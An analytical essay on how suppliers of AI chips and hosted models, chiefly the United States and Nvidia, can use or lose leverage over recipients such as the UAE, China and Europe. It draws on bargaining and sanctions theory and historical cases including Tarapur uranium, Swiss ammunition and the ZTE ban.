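Before a mining company digs a mine, it can choose among countries, so governments offer it tax cuts. Afterwards it can't move the mine, so the host government can raise its taxes or add conditions. Raymond Vernon described this "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He expected host governments to ask "What have you done for me lately?" once the company had arrived, as quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of his work.

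An American cloud company that builds its own data centre in Abu Dhabi is in the same position as the mining company. A company that only sells the chips has no such investment to lose, but once the chips are working, the buyer needs the seller less for a while. Vernon's theory therefore predicts that a chip supplier has the most leverage just before delivery.

However, chips go out of date, unlike a copper mine. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It found that bargaining power mattered in manufacturing too, but that the companies' position did not inherently weaken with time as it did in mining and oil. A plausible reason is that a seized factory soon needs new designs, while a seized mine yields the same copper as before. Governments can still weaken the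 companies' position by law, and in India foreign manufacturers lost bargaining power over the fifteen years after the country passed restrictive legislation. Nvidia's position looks more like the manufacturers' as long as each generation of chips is much better than the last. If progress slowed, the buyer's installed chips would stay useful for longer, as a mine does.

When a hosted model runs in the supplier's home state, the customer makes the investment that can't be taken elsewhere. A company that has spent a year building its software around one model is easier to pressure than when it signed up. In Vernon's terms, bargaining power shifts towards the supplier.

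### Control of a hub

Hirschman looked at pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at whole networks. Banks around the world, for instance, send each other payment instructions through a single service, SWIFT, largely because other banks already use it. New members join the biggest hub, which makes it bigger, and no bank can easily leave on its own. Companies build such hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

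To use a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and offices that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that in international banking the United States, together with its allies, could both obtain data and cut foreigners off. On the internet, it could make American companies hand over data but had no comparable means of making them cut foreigners off. The European Union had authority over SWIFT but used it much less because it had no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office.

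Nvidia is a hub. Its chief executive estimates, in The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, that it receives about 40 per cent of capital spending by the major cloud companies and 80 per cent of that by other operators of AI infrastructure. BIS can order Nvidia to stop selling, so chips give the United States a strong chokepoint. But they give Washington little information, because an installed chip sends it no data unless someone adds software to do so.

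Hosted models make it possible both to read users' requests and to shut users out, because every request passes through the supplier's machines. In 2019 the theory would have predicted that the US government could read requests but not shut anyone out. The letter that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 suggests that officials have since found a way to cut off access, although no court has approved it.

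The theory also has a limit that matters for AI. The world oil market has many sellers and no hub, so no state can control it from one point. Openly published models are similarly hard to control, because a customer with enough chips can switch to one without anyone's permission.

### Why friends give way more than rivals

Some very dependent countries still refuse to give in. In August 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. The sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but its army stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out. In 1991 and 1992 the United States put much milder pressure on Israel by withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees until it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the June 1992 election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the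 terms in August.

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) starts from this contrast. Israel's concession was less complete than it sounds, because Rabin let builders finish thousands of homes already under way, but Israel still gave up far more than Iraq did under sanctions alone.

Drezner explains the difference by what each side expects from the future. If a country expects many more quarrels with the sender, it has two reasons to hold out. The sender could use whatever it gains now in the next dispute, and a country that gives in once looks easier to push again. A friendly country worries less about this and mostly compares the cost of the sanctions with the cost of the concession. The sender's incentives run the other way. It is eager to punish a rival, even at some cost to itself, and reluctant to threaten a friend unless the friend would suffer much more than it would. These are the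 results that Drezner predicts:

| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient would suffer much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| The recipient would suffer only a little more | The sender makes no threat | Minor concessions |

*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) tests these ideas statistically and reports strong support. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) reports that sanctions by several countries together have done no better than sanctions by one, and in some tests worse. This result is harder to explain, but governments may build coalitions mainly in the hardest cases. For a supplier, a coalition also closes off other sellers, which matters most when the aim is to keep goods away from someone.

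This theory predicts that the United States would get large concessions from the UAE by threatening to withhold chips, and small ones from China. It also predicts fewer threats between friendly countries over hosted models, because a customer that can switch in two weeks would not suffer much more from a cut-off than the supplier.

In *How not to sanction*, Drezner again discusses the sanctions on Iraq, along with those that the Trump administration reimposed on Iran in 2018. Both did crippling damage but won no observable concessions. Yet after the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq. The sanctions may have helped stop Iraq from rearming even though it never openly gave way. A ban on chips for China could likewise slow Chinese developers without changing Chinese policy.

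### How soon each cut-off hurts

Suppose that the leading companies' computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year, and that a recipient has been keeping pace with them. If it gets no new chips, it keeps everything it has. But after a year the leaders have 2.5 times as much as before, so its relative position has fallen to 1 divided by 2.5, or 40 per cent of what it was. After two years it is at 1 divided by 2.5 squared, or 16 per cent. Published estimates of the actual growth in AI computing power run from a little over double to more than triple a year, which makes a large difference:

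| Time without new chips | If capacity doubles each year | If it grows 2.5 times | If it grows 3.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 6 months | 71% | 63% | 55% |
| 1 year | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 years | 25% | 16% | 9% |

These figures matter to a developer that competes with the leaders. A bank that uses chips to detect fraud, by contrast, may need about as much computing next year as this year, so a ban on new chips might not affect it until its old ones wear out.

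A customer whose hosted service is cut off loses all of that computing immediately, but it recovers once it finds a replacement. If that takes two weeks, it loses 14 days of computing. For a recipient that had planned to keep pace with growth of 2.5 times a year, a chip ban takes about 110 days to cause the same loss. This figure comes from adding up the share of planned computing that the recipient lacks each day until the total reaches 14 full days. By then the hosted customer has recovered, but the chip recipient's shortfall keeps growing.

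How much a ban achieves therefore depends largely on how long the recipient takes to find another chip supplier. If it finds an equally good one after three months and then grows as fast as the leaders, it stays at about 80 per cent of its old position relative to them. If it takes 18 months, it stays at about 25 per cent. In September 2020, Huawei lost access to the chips that TSMC made for it. It released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor almost three years later, in August 2023, and that processor was still some years behind the best. A three-year gap would leave an AI developer at 6 per cent of its old position.

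Advance notice of a cut-off helps the recipient. A recipient that can buy a year's growth in advance starts the ban with 2.5 times its present capacity and falls behind only after the first year. Each month's growth bought in advance delays the ban's effects by a month, if the recipient has the money and electricity and the supplier has the chips. G42 could in principle delay the effects of losing its status until early 2028 by stocking up before its April 2027 deadline.

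A threat also gives the target time to prepare. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western politicians talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT. The head of VTB, a big Russian bank, said this would put the countries on the verge of war, according to Farrell and Newman. Obama administration officials later argued that the threat had kept Russia from going further in Ukraine, but this is hard to verify. Meanwhile, Russia built its own financial messaging system. When Western governments removed several Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022, payments inside Russia kept working.

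### Arms supplies as leverage

The best statistical evidence on a supplier's leverage comes from arms. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to make recipients of arms comply with American wishes. He tested sixteen possible reasons for success with a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds while holding the others constant. Five made success more likely:

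- The United States promised or gave something, rather than threatening or punishing.
- It wanted to change the recipient's foreign policy. By analogy, the UAE might find it easier to stop re-exports than to hand G42 to American owners.
- The recipient had a civilian government. This fits the Israeli case, where voters could replace a prime minister who would not give way.
- The United States supplied more of the recipient's arms, as Hirschman would expect.
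- The attempt came in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

The data give an incomplete picture of leverage. American officials chose when to use it, and they may have offered rewards mostly to governments that were already close to agreeing, which would make promises look more effective than they were. A list of attempts also leaves out recipients that behaved well because they expected trouble if they didn't.

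Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, helps with this last problem by separating three kinds of power that a supplier may seek. Bargaining power wins a particular concession, structural power limits the recipient's choices, and hegemonic power affects what the recipient sees as its own interests. For example, a Gulf state that has built its data centres around Nvidia's chips has fewer choices than before, even if it never receives a threat.

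### Uranium for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. India accepted international inspections of the plant in return. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor that Canada had supplied.

American fuel kept coming for a time, with delays. Then Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which in effect barred fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused and argued that a new American law couldn't change an existing contract. President Carter approved two more shipments in 1980 over the objections of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Senate allowed them by a two-vote margin.

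In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The United States had good reason to help find a replacement, because if it had simply broken the contract, India could have claimed that it no longer had to allow inspections at Tarapur, or that it could extract plutonium from the plant's used fuel. France stopped supplying in 1993, after it too began to demand inspections of all of a customer's sites. China then sold India fuel for Tarapur, and Russia did so from 2001.

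India kept its military sites closed and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, so the cut-off failed to achieve what the 1978 act demanded. But the main nuclear exporters had also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the 1974 test, and most of them refused to sell to India. By the 2000s, India's reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. Under a deal that the exporters approved in 2008, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection in return for access to foreign fuel. Refusal by nearly all the exporters won this partial concession after three decades, whereas Tarapur had needed only one willing seller at a time to stay supplied.

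A chip supplier could lose access for inspections in the same way. A Malaysian operator that expects no more chips from Nvidia has little reason to keep running Nvidia's monitoring program or to let an auditor in.

### Ammunition from Switzerland

Switzerland requires most buyers of its arms to ask before passing them on, and its neutrality keeps it from arming either side in a war. In 2022 Germany asked whether it could send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft tank. Switzerland refused, and refused again when Germany repeated the request.

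The German arms company Rheinmetall then set up a production line at Unterlüß in northern Germany. The government ordered 300,000 rounds in February 2023, and Rheinmetall delivered the first that September, about 17 months after the first refusal. Rheinmetall could do this quickly because it already made such ammunition elsewhere. A country that wanted to replace Nvidia would have to match both its chip designs and TSMC's factories.

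This case shows how a right of veto can harm the country that holds it, though it doesn't test a threat, because Switzerland wasn't trying to change German policy. German politicians began to question buying from a supplier that might block the use of its goods in an emergency. Swiss arms exports fell by about 27 per cent in 2023, though much of that drop came from the end of a large order for Qatar. In December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to let about 25 mostly Western countries pass on Swiss arms without asking permission, unless the government decides otherwise. Opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum.

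### Chinese buyers and American chips

In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. By June it had agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban in July.

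The ban disciplined the company about as successfully as a cut-off can. But Farrell and Newman point out that it also appears to have set off a major rethink in Beijing about relying on foreign chips. China had already been subsidising its chip industry on a large scale since 2014, but the ban gave people there a vivid reason to support that policy.

The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. Commerce secretary Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". This resembles the strategy Hirschman described, but it works badly if the supplier announces it. According to the Financial Times, senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and regulators then pressed companies to stop ordering the chip. China later told new data centres that receive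 state money to use only Chinese AI chips. When the United States approved the much faster H200, Beijing kept most of the licensed chips waiting in Hong Kong.

Threatening to withhold chips puts little pressure on the Chinese government, which is already keeping them out. The threat matters more to Chinese companies, which ordered H200s when they were allowed to. Some have also gone to Malaysia or Indonesia for better chips. The United States therefore still has leverage over ByteDance, but much less over the Chinese government, which can tell ByteDance what to buy.

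### Europe and the Gulf look for alternatives

In February 2025 President Trump placed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package. Vernon described the general problem in 1981, calling companies "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence" (quoted in Eden).

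Other European public bodies have made similar moves. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved its email off Microsoft's software in 2025, and in January 2026 the French government said its civil servants would switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service by 2027. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its services in Europe. The promise may reassure customers, but Anthropic obeyed the Fable 5 order before any court had ruled on it.

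Europe is reducing its dependence on American technology where switching is easy, as with video calls, but increasing it where switching is hard. American companies hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European ones about 15 per cent. The EU also wants to build AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and most of those chips would presumably come from Nvidia.

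European governments have leverage that most recipients lack. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, so European governments could retaliate against a serious American cut-off. This fits Farrell and Newman's expectation that close allies are the most likely to control hubs of their own or be able to build alternatives. Allies may give way more readily than rivals, but they can also do more damage if they decide to leave.

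The pressure to diversify in the Gulf has come partly from threats unrelated to the Gulf's own conduct. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. David Bach, who runs the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable American policy was a risk for the region but also a great opportunity, because companies want their digital services in more stable places. Ammar Alali, who runs the Saudi cooling company Strataphy, said he would welcome restrictions on his American competitors, although he did not expect it to go that far. Hirschman's interest groups can therefore form on either side. But even Strataphy depends on the chips, because the saving it offers on cooling costs could fall from 65 per cent to about 50 per cent if its customers had to use ones that need colder water.

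Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that sells governments AI they can run on their own premises, remains committed to Nvidia and plans to install 3,000 of its newest chips in Switzerland. Its chief executive, Eric Leandri, doesn't think the Gulf needs to rebuild the whole technology industry for itself.

According to EnterpriseAM, Soliman, the Middle East Institute analyst, sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies, and doubts that a change in which party controls Congress would reverse the relationship. Gulf investment has also made American companies more dependent on the Gulf. MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. But no Gulf investor holds the 5 per cent of Anthropic that would require disclosure, so these stakes give Abu Dhabi friends in American business more than control.

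### Saving a threat or using it

One reading of this record is that restraint preserves leverage. The ban on ZTE gave China's chip programme new urgency, the Swiss veto helped create a German factory, and the case of one prosecutor's email account made officials across Europe think about their own. Farrell and Newman argue more generally that the more a state exploits its hold on a network, the more others will try to weaken it. On this view, the United States should keep chips flowing to friendly countries and let their dependence grow.

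The opposite reading is that leverage is worth little if it is never used. Shamir conceded nothing while he thought the guarantees might still come. When G42 gave up its Huawei equipment, the United States was already controlling chip exports to the UAE, so G42 knew it could be refused chips. Leverage may also shrink whether or not the supplier uses it. China was building its own chip industry anyway, and a threat that might have worked in 2018 could be useless by 2030.

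A simple calculation shows where the two readings differ. Let V be the value of the concession to the supplier, and p the chance that the recipient makes it. If the recipient refuses, the supplier carries out the cut-off at a cost C. Whether or not it concedes, the recipient starts looking for other suppliers as soon as it hears the threat, which costs the supplier D in lost sales and influence. On average, the supplier gains from the threat if p is greater than (C + D) / (V + C). With V at $100 million, C at $40 million and D at $30 million, the chance of success must be above 50 per cent. If D is zero, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent.

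People who favour restraint think D is large, while people who favour using the threat think D is small because the recipient is already looking elsewhere. Each group has a point, but about different countries. For China, D is close to zero because the government has already decided to do without American chips where it can, but p is also very low. For the UAE, both are high. The United States therefore has the most to gain from threatening the same countries where a threat would most damage its own interests.

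Restraint therefore seems the better general policy towards friendly recipients, as long as they still lose something when they break the terms. A supplier can keep its threats credible by enforcing small, published conditions every time, for example by holding back one shipment when a report is late. Recipients then learn what to expect without coming to doubt their whole supply.

### When a threat is likely to pay

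A threat has the best chance when most of these things are true:

- The recipient can't replace the product before the loss hurts. The supplier should ask the other sellers what they would do, since at Tarapur there was always one willing to step in.
- The recipient expects to get on with the supplier afterwards.
- The demand is specific and the recipient can meet it. A cloud company can drop a named customer by Friday, but it cannot promise that no Chinese engineer will ever use its chips.
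- The supplier makes the demand privately. A government can quietly tighten its customs checks, but it may have to refuse if the newspapers present this as surrender.
- The recipient believes that compliance will keep the supply going. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied deterrence, argued that a threat needs this assurance to work. A tax on every American data centre abroad offers none, because no host can avoid it by behaving well.
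- The supplier can tell whether the recipient has complied, and can afford to carry out the threat if it hasn't.
- The recipient has not had months to stock up.

BIS could meet most of these conditions with an operator in Johor that rents too many chips to a Chinese developer. It could privately tell the operator that it will grant the next licence if the operator reduces the service by a certain date, and refuse it otherwise. If it complied, the operator would lose part of one contract but keep its future supply. If BIS instead threatened all of Malaysia over the same contract, honest operators would have as much reason as the guilty one to look for Chinese chips.
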